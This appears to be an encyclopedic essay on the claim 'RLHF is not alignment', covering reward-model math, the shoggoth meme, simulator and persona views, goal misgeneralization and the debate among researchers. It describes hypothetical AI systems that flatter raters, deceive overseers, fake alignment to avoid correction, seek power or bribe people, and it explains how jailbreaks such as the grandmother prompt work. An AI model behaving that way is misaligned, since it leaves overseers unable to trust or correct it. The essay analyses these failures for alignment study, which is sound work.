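# "RLHF is not alignment": the claim that human feedback changes a model's behavior but not its goals

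## How RLHF works and what the slogan says about it

AI companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn language models into assistants. People compare a model's outputs, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Alignment is, roughly, the match between an AI system and what people want from it. In its plainest form, the slogan "RLHF is not alignment" means that RLHF changes a model's behavior but not its goals. The slogan circulates on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and among critics of AI companies, who often add that developers patch one visible fault at a time and then assume the patched model is safe.

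### From base model to assistant

Training starts from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Good answers get some of that probability, but so do evasions, insults and bomb recipes, because the web text it learned from contains all of them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) defines RLHF as three connected processes applied to such a model. People give feedback on its outputs, a second model learns to imitate their evaluations, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. In practice, developers repeat this cycle.

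The feedback usually takes the form of comparisons, in which the model writes two replies to one prompt and a person picks the better one. Comparisons are useful where no answer key exists. *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on the method, contrasts math answers and software tests, which a program can check, with questions such as which of two poems is better. Training can also require little feedback. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* recalls an early demonstration in which about 900 bits of human feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A reward function that researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

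People cannot rate every reply a model produces in training, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. It takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a number, r(x, y). Suppose a person preferred reply A to reply B. The usual pairwise loss for that comparison is

loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the gap between the two rewards into a predicted probability that a person will prefer A. A gap of 2 in A's favor gives a probability of 88%. The loss is then about 0.13 if the person chose A and about 2.13 if they chose B, in which case training pushes the two rewards toward the opposite order. Only gaps enter the loss, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. The reward predicts human approval, and it measures truth or benefit only as far as the people who made the comparisons could recognize them.

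In the reinforcement learning step, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Too much of this training produces odd failures. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells how OpenAI researchers trained a model against a reward for positive sentiment. Wedding parties scored best, and the model steered every prompt toward one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as over-optimization, where the outputs satisfy the scoring function but aren't what the developers wanted.

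The standard precaution is a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. Write π₀ for the base model's probabilities and π for those of the model in training. The objective is to maximize

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the replies the new model gives. The constant β sets the price of departure. This objective has an exact optimum:

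π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one step. Substituting the formula for π* into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π equals π*.

### A worked example

Take one prompt, three possible replies and β = 1.

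| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(reward) | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.2 | −2 | 0.027 | 1% |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 18% |
| Helpful | 0.3 | +2 | 2.217 | 81% |

The probability of the harmful reply falls from one in five to about one in a hundred. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives this effect as the safety rationale for RLHF: training makes harmless behavior more likely if raters consistently reward it.

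The mixture in the table is optimal because its reward, minus the KL penalty, is higher than that of giving the helpful reply every time. The mixture earns a reward of 1.60 with a penalty of 0.59, for a net 1.01. Always giving the helpful reply would earn 2 with a penalty of 1.20, for a net 0.80. A lower β reduces the penalty for departing from the base model, and at β = 0.5 the probability of the harmful reply drops to about one in 4,600. No finite reward takes it to zero, because the formula multiplies the base probability by a positive number. If the probability is 1%, somebody who asks for a hundred independent replies has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful one.

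The optimum also applies to each prompt separately. Suppose a user finds an odd phrasing under which the base model would give the harmful reply with probability 0.9, the neutral one 0.08 and the helpful one 0.02. With the same rewards and the same β, the trained model gives the harmful reply about 35% of the time, even though the rewards are correct. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training, could succeed in this way even against ideal RLHF.

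Real training only approximates the formula, and the formula gives good results only if the rewards are good. A commenter on Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022) imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards between 0 and 100, plus one outlier that the reward model scores at 100,000. Any β low enough for the ordinary rewards to matter puts nearly all the probability on the outlier.

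All of this concerns outputs, and many different internal arrangements could produce the same three percentages. The formula doesn't show which one training has built. Sam Marks gave a toy example in the same discussion. A model blends three components, of which one aims for replies that are both true and persuasive, one for true replies, and one for persuasive replies. Raters reward only persuasiveness, and training can change only the blend, so it puts all the weight on whichever component persuades best. The model ends up truthful if that is the true-and-persuasive component, but truthfulness falls to zero if it is the merely persuasive one, even though the reward favors persuasive replies in both cases. Marks was skeptical that his example had much to do with what goes wrong in actual RLHF, and it leaves out the KL penalty, but it shows that a reward on outputs can leave open which mechanism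 produces them.

In its plainest form, the slogan claims that RLHF leaves a model's goals unchanged, which is a stronger claim than that it leaves them open. Reinforcement learning alters the model's parameters, so something inside the model must change, but algebra about output probabilities cannot settle whether its goals do.

### Where the wording comes from

The exact phrase "RLHF is not alignment" has no known first use. It is a label for several related claims that are older than any one wording. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Shlegeris complained that arguments over whether RLHF was "a promising alignment strategy" or "just capabilities research" (work that makes AI more powerful without making it safer) conflated several different questions. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, from early 2023, includes the line "Bad agents are still there beneath" in its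 entry on superficially aligned agents. The shoggoth meme, a drawing of a tentacled monster behind a smiley-face mask, illustrates the same idea.

*The Compendium* (Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, 2024), a separate work despite the similar title, makes a later version of the claim. It argues that AI could cause human extinction, and it groups RLHF with other fine-tuning as "Whack-A-Mole fixes", which are about "teaching the system to not demonstrate problematic behavior" and do not fundamentally fix it. Readers objected that a model that learns to avoid bad behavior in some cases also avoids it in others. The procedure gives this objection some support. A reward model scores replies that nobody has rated, and one comparison can change the scores of many similar replies, so RLHF does not correct behaviors one at a time, even in principle. Only experiments can show how far the learned avoidance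 extends.

The claim also appears in academic writing. In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) calls RLHF "surface-level" because it adjusts a model's output distribution without restructuring its internal organization. Chai compares it to a city with no property rights or traffic laws, where order depends on a policeman watching every transaction. Chai wants "structural" alignment, an internal organization that makes bad outputs difficult to produce, and describes a model with only behavioral alignment as "one clever prompt away from misalignment." Chai also grants that RLHF has turned erratic text generators into systems that are helpful, honest and harmless in most interactions, and calls the method indispensable for now. The paper's weak point is the statement that a model's internal representations "remain unconstrained" by RLHF. Chai argues for this by analogy and reports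 no measurement of any model's internals. Because those internals produce the outputs, constraining the outputs must also constrain the internals somewhat, though how tightly is an open question.

### What "alignment" and "RLHF" mean in the dispute

Chai's two kinds of alignment resemble two senses of "aligned" that recur throughout the argument, one about behavior and the other about goals. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential safety, uses the behavioral sense, counting an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity. In the goal sense, a system is aligned if its underlying goal fits what people want. The underlying goal is whatever inside the system would explain its choices across situations, including ones unlike its training. An argument in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Alignment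 is not that hard* relies on the goal sense: a model may understand human morality perfectly, but "the issue is whether it cares."

If alignment means good behavior, "RLHF is not alignment" looks too strong. The model in the worked example behaves much more as people want after training than before, which is a partial success. We can conclude very little from the same numbers if alignment means having the right goals. The two senses become closer as the range of situations widens. If a model behaved well in every situation it could ever meet, including those where it had power and nobody was watching, objecting to its goals would have little practical meaning. Most of the disagreement is therefore about situations that nobody has tested, and about whether good behavior in the tested ones is evidence about the rest.

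"RLHF" has a narrow and a broad sense as well. In the narrow sense, it is the procedure above, with unaided people making the comparisons. In the broad sense, it is any scheme that pretrains a model and then fine-tunes it on an overseer's evaluations. The overseer may be a person with AI assistance, and the evaluations may cover inputs that adversarial testers chose to bring out the model's worst behavior. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, following a suggestion from the researcher davidad, calls these "Vanilla" and "Broadly-Construed" RLHF. He thought it uncontroversial that the narrow version is not sufficient for alignment and that the very broad version is plausibly useful. The controversial question, in his view, was whether schemes that use RLHF as a building block are promising. Two people can argue about the slogan without noticing that one means the narrow procedure and the other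 the broad one.

### Three readings of the slogan

The slogan runs together at least three claims:

1. RLHF does not fix a model's underlying goals (the goals reading).
2. RLHF fails once people can no longer judge the outputs (the oversight reading).
3. Progress on RLHF should not count as progress on alignment (the progress reading).

The goals reading is the plainest form of the slogan. Shlegeris argues that even if the feedback were perfect, a model whose strategy was to behave well until it had a chance to grab power would probably be able to grab it. A commenter replied that this problem is not specific to RLHF, because any reinforcement learning that rewards and penalizes only outputs has it. If that is right, the goals reading applies to a much larger class of methods, and better human raters would not solve the problem. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* notes that DeepMind fine-tuned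 only the upper 16 layers of its dialogue model Sparrow, and speculates that fine-tuning in general leaves the lower layers mostly unchanged. That is a reason to think old capabilities, such as the ability to write as a villain, survive the training, but it does not show that the model wants to act as one.

The oversight reading is about whether people can supervise a model reliably, and it does not depend on the model having hidden goals. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* grants that RLHF "works pretty well for current models" but predicts that it will not scale to superhuman ones, because people will not be able to supervise them reliably. Shlegeris separates two ways this can happen. Overseers may not know whether an action is good, so their feedback cannot select for good actions. The more serious problem, which better optimization makes worse, is that they may be confidently wrong,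 so that their feedback selects for models that deceive them.

The progress reading of the slogan is about what the field should conclude from RLHF's success. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* argues that RLHF speeds up AI development by making AI more useful, persuades people that the alignment problem may be close to solved, and hides faults that researchers would otherwise study. It gives the example that the same method can train a model to remove spam, if raters reward good moderation, or to write spam, if they reward text that makes them want to buy. This shows that RLHF trains a model toward the preferences of whoever does the rating, but not that it hides anything. One reply in the discussion was that RLHF's developers probably never meant it to solve value alignment, and that the disagreement is really about different views of AI risk.

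Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* defends the oversight reading while praising RLHF's results on present models. Shlegeris thinks that building a very powerful AI using RLHF with feedback from unaided people is "pretty likely to go badly". His reasons fall under both the goals and oversight readings. But he also expects a large share of the best alignment research to use RLHF as a building block, which conflicts with the progress reading.

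## Whether a model has goals beneath the trained persona

If RLHF changes a model's behavior but not its goals, the model must have goals that its behavior doesn't show. People usually picture such a model as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*. The shoggoths' makers bred them as servants, but they developed minds of their own and rebelled.

### The shoggoth meme

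On December 30, 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, somebody on Twitter wrote that people couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, and so had modified it to be understandable. The user @TetraspaceWest replied with a drawing of two shoggoths. The first was labeled "GPT-3". The second, labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF", was the same creature with a small smiley-face mask on one tentacle.

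A later version of the meme, by the artist @anthrupad, uses labels to show how a model is trained. Know Your Meme dates it to February 5, 2023. Nathan Lambert explains the labels in *What's With the Shoggoths?*. The monster is the base model's text prediction. A small human face stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and the smiley is RLHF, the "cherry on top". Elon Musk tweeted a shoggoth later that month, and Kevin Roose wrote about the meme in *The New York Times* in May.

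@TetraspaceWest told Roose that the shoggoth stood for something that "thinks in a way that humans don't understand", and that the comparison didn't necessarily imply that a language model was evil or sentient. O'Toole (2024), in *Meme in AI*, a note to the American Dialect Society that quotes Roose's article, goes further and takes the drawing to mean that AI systems are indifferent to human needs and use the mask to pretend to care. The slogan depends on an interpretation closer to O'Toole's, because a thing can be very strange without having hidden aims. Farrell and Shalizi, in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, call markets and bureaucracies much older cousins of language models. A market, for example, is inhuman and hard to understand, but people don't generally think it is pretending to be friendly.

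### A hidden agent, a simulator or a pile of masks

The model beneath the persona, sometimes pictured as a shoggoth wearing a mask, may be an agent with goals of its own that plays the helpful assistant because doing so serves them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) compares this to an actor playing Hamlet who has the character call for higher pay for actors. Knowing Hamlet's character wouldn't help anyone predict that line. The model's goals might also be nothing like a human actor's, and in a situation far from its training it could drop the persona and pursue them openly. If this is true, the slogan is right or nearly right, because RLHF would have taught the model to play the assistant better.

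Others think the model has no goals beneath the persona. Lambert traces this view to the pseudonymous writer Janus, who argued on LessWrong in September 2022 that a base model is a simulator of the text it learned from. In this view, the model generates characters, none of which is its real identity. The blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea to RLHF in January 2023. If you punish a simulator for simulating bad characters, he wrote, "it will start simulating good characters", until it only plays the helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

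On the simulator view, the slogan is partly right. RLHF doesn't give the simulator good goals, but the simulator had no bad ones to replace. The goals that matter belong to the character it simulates, and RLHF changes which character appears. RLHF can still fail if it selects the wrong character or an unusual prompt brings back another one.

In March 2023, the LessWrong user Robert_AIZI went further in *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?*, proposing that a language model is a giant pile of masks with no true self. The discussion includes a thought experiment about an AI that becomes a benevolent ruler if the first word of its prompt has an even number of letters, and turns the world into paperclips if the number is odd. Any single goal that covered both behaviors would be too broad to predict anything. If real models are like this, they have no underlying goal for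 RLHF to leave unchanged.

The writer Gwern replied that masks don't compute anything, so something underneath must do the acting. On Gwern's account, the actor infers who is speaking in a text and imitates that person. This also explains a well-known type of jailbreak, in which a user asks the model to play a grandmother whose bedtime story is a recipe for napalm. Very little text exists in which an AI assistant pretends to be a grandmother, so the grandmother tends to replace the assistant.

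Gwern is surely right that some mechanism produces the characters. Whether that mechanism has goals depends on what "goal" means, and another commenter distinguished two senses. In the behavioral sense, a model has the goal of predicting text if its behavior has the effect of predicting text well. In the mechanistic sense, a goal is an internal representation that the model compares with what it perceives and uses to make decisions. The hidden-agent picture requires a goal in the mechanistic sense, and the existence of a mechanism that produces the characters doesn't show that it has one.

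One participant argued that a model would develop goals beneath its trained persona as it became more capable. On this view, a process that simulates a brilliant character must be at least as capable as the character, and once the process became generally intelligent, its rules of thumb would amount to goals. Robert_AIZI answered that physics produces intelligent people without being intelligent. The participant replied that physics works out every detail, whereas a language model has limited computing power and must select the details that matter. This is a reason to expect sophisticated machinery inside a good predictor, but it isn't evidence that the machinery has goals. The participant conceded that the evidence was "Nothing decisive one way or another".

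### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues give the current form of the simulator view. In their "persona selection model", a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and post-training (RLHF and any other training that turns a base model into an assistant) refines one of them, the Assistant. Users of the product mostly talk to this character. Marks and colleagues leave open whether any goals exist outside it.

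They describe a range of possibilities, with the hidden agent at one end. At the other end, the model is like an operating system running a simulation and the Assistant is like a person inside it, so all the goals are the Assistant's. In between is a "router", a simple mechanism that picks which character to play. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users engaged. The router might learn to switch to whichever character holds a given user's attention. The product would then have engagement as a goal even if none of its characters did. That goal would come from the training and be fairly crude and predictable.

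Some behavior counts against a strong version of the claim that a hidden agent lies beneath the persona. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it continued with the code of a notebook file instead of writing a poem, as if the request were a line in a document. Outside chats, Marks and colleagues usually see no more sign of coherent goals in trained models than in base models.

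Proponents of the persona selection model acknowledge that much more reinforcement learning could give a language model goals that belong to no persona. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior with no characters to draw on, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without human examples. The proponents' impression is that the persona selection model didn't become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they offer no measurement of this.

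### The argument from outputs to goals

The case for the goals reading doesn't have to start from a picture of a monster. It can start from the training procedure:

1. RLHF rewards outputs only.
2. Many internal dispositions produce the same outputs on the training prompts.
3. Nothing in the training favors the intended disposition.

Therefore, good behavior in training does not show that a model has good goals.

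Consider two hypothetical assistants. One tries to tell the truth, and the other tries to win the rater's approval. A rater asks each of them to check a short calculation that contains a mistake. Both point out the mistake, because the rater knows the right answer and would mark down anyone who missed it. As long as raters can check everything, the two assistants get identical rewards. Then a company asks for a review of 10,000 pages of accounts that nobody else will read. The truth-seeker lists the problems, and the approval-seeker writes a reassuring summary. (If raters had been easy to fool during training, the approval-seeker would have scored higher, but that is the oversight problem.)

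Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, imagine a more capable approval-seeker. RLHF trains an AI system on programmers' choices between proposed code changes, and the system ends up with the goal of getting people to click "merge". For a long time the best way to do that is to write useful code. Later it finds that it can hack into financial systems and bribe people to click. The researchers call the story quite implausible as written but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

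Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of a wrong goal that matched the intended one during training. A model shows it in a new situation if it has the abilities needed to achieve the intended goal there but its behavior fits some other goal. Under this definition, an ability counts as present if a little further tuning would bring it out. The definition uses "goal" in the behavioral sense, so a model can meet it without representing a goal internally or wanting anything.

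*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported early experiments in which an agent still got through a game's levels skillfully but no longer pursued the goal of collecting coins. Shah and colleagues describe another agent that earned rewards for visiting colored spheres in the right order. During training, a partner often showed it the order, and it learned to follow the partner. Researchers then substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still steered skillfully around obstacles, but it followed the new partner and did far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though it could see its rewards turn negative. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability rather than of goals.

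An incompetent agent and an agent with the wrong goal need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the world can help an incompetent agent, but it can also make an agent with the wrong goal better at pursuing that goal.

When a language model misbehaves, it is difficult to tell whether it learned the wrong goal from sound feedback or learned what flawed feedback taught it. Shah and colleagues offer InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, as a possible case of the first. It gave detailed advice when a user asked how to shoplift. They guess that most of its training questions were innocent, so "be informative" would have earned the same rewards as "be informative unless it does harm". But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred harmful answers, in which case the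 model learned what the feedback taught. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concludes that nobody can yet show for certain that a system in such an example has learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

### How far the premises hold

RLHF rewards only outputs, but some of the internal change from training looks like a change in preferences. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in the user's voice that gave a model one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks, half of them with the sides of the coin swapped, it generally favored the result that led to its preferred task. Its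 base model typically gave the two sides about even odds.

The model was writing the user's words here, not the Assistant's, so the preference had spread beyond the role that post-training mainly shapes. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The model itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, or the model may have learned to predict situations that turn out as the Assistant would like. In all three, training changed what the model favors. The test can't show how much of this is due to RLHF in the narrow sense, because post-training includes other methods.

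Most of a post-trained model's internal machinery seems to predate post-training, however. Researchers can break a network's activity into components called features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. Training can still change behavior a great deal by using existing features differently. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

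The premise that many dispositions produce the same outputs is true, but it applies to any training by example. Shah and colleagues found the same problem without reinforcement learning. They showed Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When it was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" All ten examples were consistent with a rule of always asking at least one question. If this premise means that RLHF is not alignment, then training on good examples that people wrote by hand is not alignment either.

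A model's answers may not even show whether it is lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies or to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, and its answers would be the same either way.

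Good behavior is still evidence about a model's goals. Suppose you think a training run has a 40% chance of producing a truth-seeker, a 10% chance of producing an approval-seeker, and a 50% chance of producing a careless assistant that gets many checkable questions wrong. The trained model then answers every checkable question correctly, which rules out the careless assistant. The chance that the model is a truth-seeker, as intended, doubles to 80%, and the chance that it is an approval-seeker doubles to 20%. But the odds between those two are still four to one, and more correct answers of the same kind would not change them.

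The argument then depends on where the four-to-one ratio came from. The premise that nothing favors the intended disposition addresses this, and it is the weakest of the three. Networks have inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Shah and colleagues say that these biases will typically make either the intended goal or the wrong one much more likely, and that the idea of goal misgeneralization doesn't predict which.

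Marks and colleagues think the bias favors personas. A base model can already simulate people who pursue goals, so adapting one of them is an easier way to fit the training than building a new agent from scratch. They compare this with evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. If they are right, alien goals are less likely. But their argument doesn't make approval-seeking less likely, because human writing includes many flatterers, and a flatterer is as easy to adapt as an honest adviser.

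Developers can also make a model more or less likely to learn the intended goal through their choice of training examples. In a simple game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent collects apples and picks up shields to protect itself from monsters. Agents trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around, kept gathering too many shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on games of 100 steps also experienced the period without monsters, and they behaved correctly. But it is hard to know in advance which situations to include, and some, such as a real chance to seize power, would be hard to include at all.

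More variety helps least against a model that behaves well to keep its developers from shutting it down, because such a model would pass any test it recognized. Shah and colleagues place some hope in interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, because a model that deceives people must in some sense know that they would object, and researchers might find that knowledge inside it. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that their examples are weak evidence of how often training yields the wrong goal, because they designed many of them to show the failure. Only experiments on how trained behavior generalizes can show how often it happens.

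### No guarantee, or no change?

The argument supports the claim that RLHF does not guarantee good goals, but not the slogan's literal claim that RLHF leaves goals unchanged. For the literal claim to be true, the base model must already have had goals, and training must not have changed them. On the simulator and pile-of-masks views, the base model had no goals, and the coin-flip test suggests that post-training changes at least some preferences.

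An assistant whose goal is its raters' approval is a counterexample to the plain form of the claim. A base model has no raters to please, so the assistant must have picked up that goal in training. Anyone who worries that RLHF will produce such assistants believes that it changes goals for the worse.

The plain form of the claim would be true of a model that already had a goal of its own when RLHF began, understood that it was in training, and gave the raters what they wanted in order to keep that goal. Such a model would earn full reward from the start, so training would do little to change the goal. To show that a particular model is like this, a critic would need evidence about that model, because RLHF also rewards only outputs when a model has no such goal.

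## The limits of human feedback and the case that RLHF is progress

Critics can fault RLHF without appealing to hidden goals, because the people who rate a model's outputs miss errors and disagree with one another. Casper and colleagues surveyed more than 250 papers and listed these weaknesses along with others that arise later in training.

### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues sort the problems by the stage of RLHF at which they arise. A few come from training the reward model and the language model together. They call a problem tractable if better RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if fully solving it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. Better RLHF can still ease fundamental problems.

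| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Policy | 4 | 2 |
| Joint training of reward model and policy | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 10 |

Casper and colleagues distinguish tractable problems with human feedback from fundamental ones. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe a tractable one, in which a robot hand was trained to grasp an object using raters who saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of grasping it, because the raters couldn't tell the difference. Developers could address this by showing raters the missing information. Extra information doesn't help when a task is too hard for people to judge, and Casper and colleagues class that problem as fundamental. They cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that people evaluating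 a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

Random mistakes by raters would mostly add noise, but training can exploit predictable ones. Casper and colleagues point out that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when wrong, and that a confident tone can get higher ratings. They also consider this problem fundamental, because people will always be fallible.

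Disagreement among raters sets another limit. In the projects that Casper and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with each other or with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time. A reward model gives each reply a single number, so it treats the disagreement as noise. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a blunt reply and 40% prefer a gentle one. The pairwise loss is lowest when the blunt reply's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the base model gives each reply half the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 is blunt 60% of the time, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1 it is blunt 98% of the time, and the minority almost never gets the reply it prefers. The outcome is the same even if the minority cares far more than the majority, because a comparison doesn't record the strength of a preference.

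The policy can go wrong even when every reward is correct, for example through goal misgeneralization or by seeking power, which is useful for almost any goal. Casper and colleagues give a mild example of power-seeking, in which a question-answering model influences people to avoid difficult topics. Goal misgeneralization and power-seeking are the only two of the survey's ten fundamental problems that bear directly on a model's goals. The other eight concern feedback and the reward model, so the survey supports the oversight reading of the slogan much more than the goals reading, although counting problems can't show which one matters most.

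Some of the fundamental problems would affect any rival method too. For example, Casper and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the difficulty of representing a diverse society is a limitation of AI alignment itself. Their "tractable" label can also be too optimistic. They apply it to vulnerability to jailbreaks, although they concede that attempts to guarantee robustness against realistic attacks have so far failed.

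People's inability to judge hard tasks may or may not be a fundamental limit of RLHF, depending partly on how broadly one defines the term. Under a broad definition, raters can use AI systems to help them find errors, which may let them judge much harder tasks. But then someone has to make sure that the AI assistant is aligned, so Casper and colleagues conclude that AI feedback can't be a complete solution.

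Casper and colleagues conclude that RLHF is useful but incomplete, and that developers should surround it with safeguards that fail in different ways, such as adversarial testing and outside audits. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous outputs will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same outputs. The researchers warn that safeguards that fail differently may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods.

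### The defense of RLHF as a first step

In January 2023, Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that popularized RLHF, defended the work he had done on it at OpenAI. He recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong once it worked. More ambitious proposals need the same techniques. In debate, for example, AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and the systems still have to be trained on the judge's expensive verdicts. Casper and colleagues quote his description of RLHF as a "basic solution" that makes it easier to work on harder alignment problems.

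Christiano wanted researchers to justify each project by the alignment failure it would help to address, rather than assume that every advance in RLHF is an advance in alignment. In another discussion, he called RLHF obviously inadequate for really powerful models. He wrote that people will eventually be unable to understand the consequences of what such a model proposes, and that RLHF can't effectively constrain a model that only pretends to be aligned.

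So one of RLHF's inventors accepts the oversight reading for very powerful systems, and much of the goals reading. In 2023 he disagreed with the pessimists largely about timing and probability. He wrote that almost all of their arguments applied only above human-level ability, and that it wasn't clear how far above. He thought their arguments showed that deceptive models were plausible, but couldn't justify a probability of 90% instead of 50%.

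Christiano also responded to the charge that RLHF had sped up AI development. One critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that ease of access and the conversational format mattered much more, and that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He cited comparisons between two earlier OpenAI models, one with RLHF and one without, which suggested a real but modest difference. These comparisons are weak evidence of how well ChatGPT would have sold without RLHF, but the critic had no better evidence for the $10 billion estimate.

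Buck Shlegeris splits the argument into separate questions and answers them differently. He regards RLHF with unaided raters as a baseline, roughly what a developer would do without trying very hard. He compares RLHF as a component of an alignment plan to backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how to adjust a network's parameters, and wouldn't call either one a plan in itself. Improving RLHF could still help. If aligning a model took thousands of labels instead of millions, a small team of the best labelers could supply them.

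Shlegeris also thinks RLHF is no more dangerous than other ways of making a model useful. It may even be safer than careful prompting, because it gets more out of a given model. Suppose a useful job needs a performance of 60, and a model could seize power once its ability reached 100. If RLHF brings out 70% of a model's ability, an ability of 86 is enough for the job. If prompting brings out only 50%, the job requires an ability of 120, which is also enough to seize power. David Dalrymple (davidad) reconstructed the argument in roughly this form. He judged it valid but doubted several premises, including that seizing power takes more ability than the useful job does.

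### Looking good and being good

davidad thought RLHF was worse than filtering, in which a model generates many replies and people or a reward model keep the best. His argument starts from systematic errors in human feedback, such as a preference for an impressive made-up answer over "I don't know." In ordinary text, looking well reasoned and being well reasoned tend to go together, and a base model preserves some of that correlation. Filtering only selects among the base model's replies, so a reply that looks good is still more likely than average to be good. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and it may find a way to make replies look better without making them any better.

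Sam Marks's toy example, in which training adjusts a blend of three components, shows how this could happen. Suppose the true-and-persuasive component contributes an average of 6 points each to truth and persuasiveness, the merely true component contributes an average of 6 to truth, and the merely persuasive one contributes an average of 9 to persuasiveness. An equal blend then averages (6 + 6)/3 = 4 for truth and (6 + 9)/3 = 5 for persuasiveness. Each component's contribution varies from reply to reply, with a standard deviation of 3.

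Raters see only persuasiveness. A developer who wants a reply that scores 9 can generate replies until one does, which takes about 430 on average. On average, half of any extra persuasiveness comes from the component that is also true, so a reply that is 4 points more persuasive than usual is 2 points more truthful. Reinforcement learning on the blend of the two components instead reaches 9 by putting all the weight on the merely persuasive one.

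| Method | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| Equal blend, no selection | 5 | 4 |
| Filtering for a persuasiveness of 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning on the blend | 9 | 0 |
| Ideal RLHF with a KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 9 | 6 |

The last row illustrates Shlegeris's reply to davidad. At the optimum under a KL penalty, replies with equal scores keep their relative odds, and the average of each trait rises by that trait's covariance with persuasiveness, divided by β. Here the covariances are 2 for persuasiveness and 1 for truth, so at β = 0.5 the averages rise by 4 and 2, the same result as filtering.

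Truth fell to zero in the third row because the only blend with a persuasiveness of 9 contains no truth. Christiano made the general point in the same discussion that, with a KL penalty, this kind of mismatch can arise only from a limit on what the model can do. Marks had noticed that his model couldn't represent the ideal distribution, and he suspected that real networks might not approximate it very well either.

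davidad hadn't known that OpenAI used a KL penalty of this kind. "I feel slightly better about RLHF now, but not much," he wrote. A negligible penalty wouldn't preserve the correlation, and a huge one would stop the model from responding to feedback at all. Shlegeris cited an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who optimized against one reward model and checked the results with a second, "gold" one. The relationship between the two scores was similar for filtering and reinforcement learning. Another commenter added that reinforcement learning had moved much further from the base model to reach the same score.

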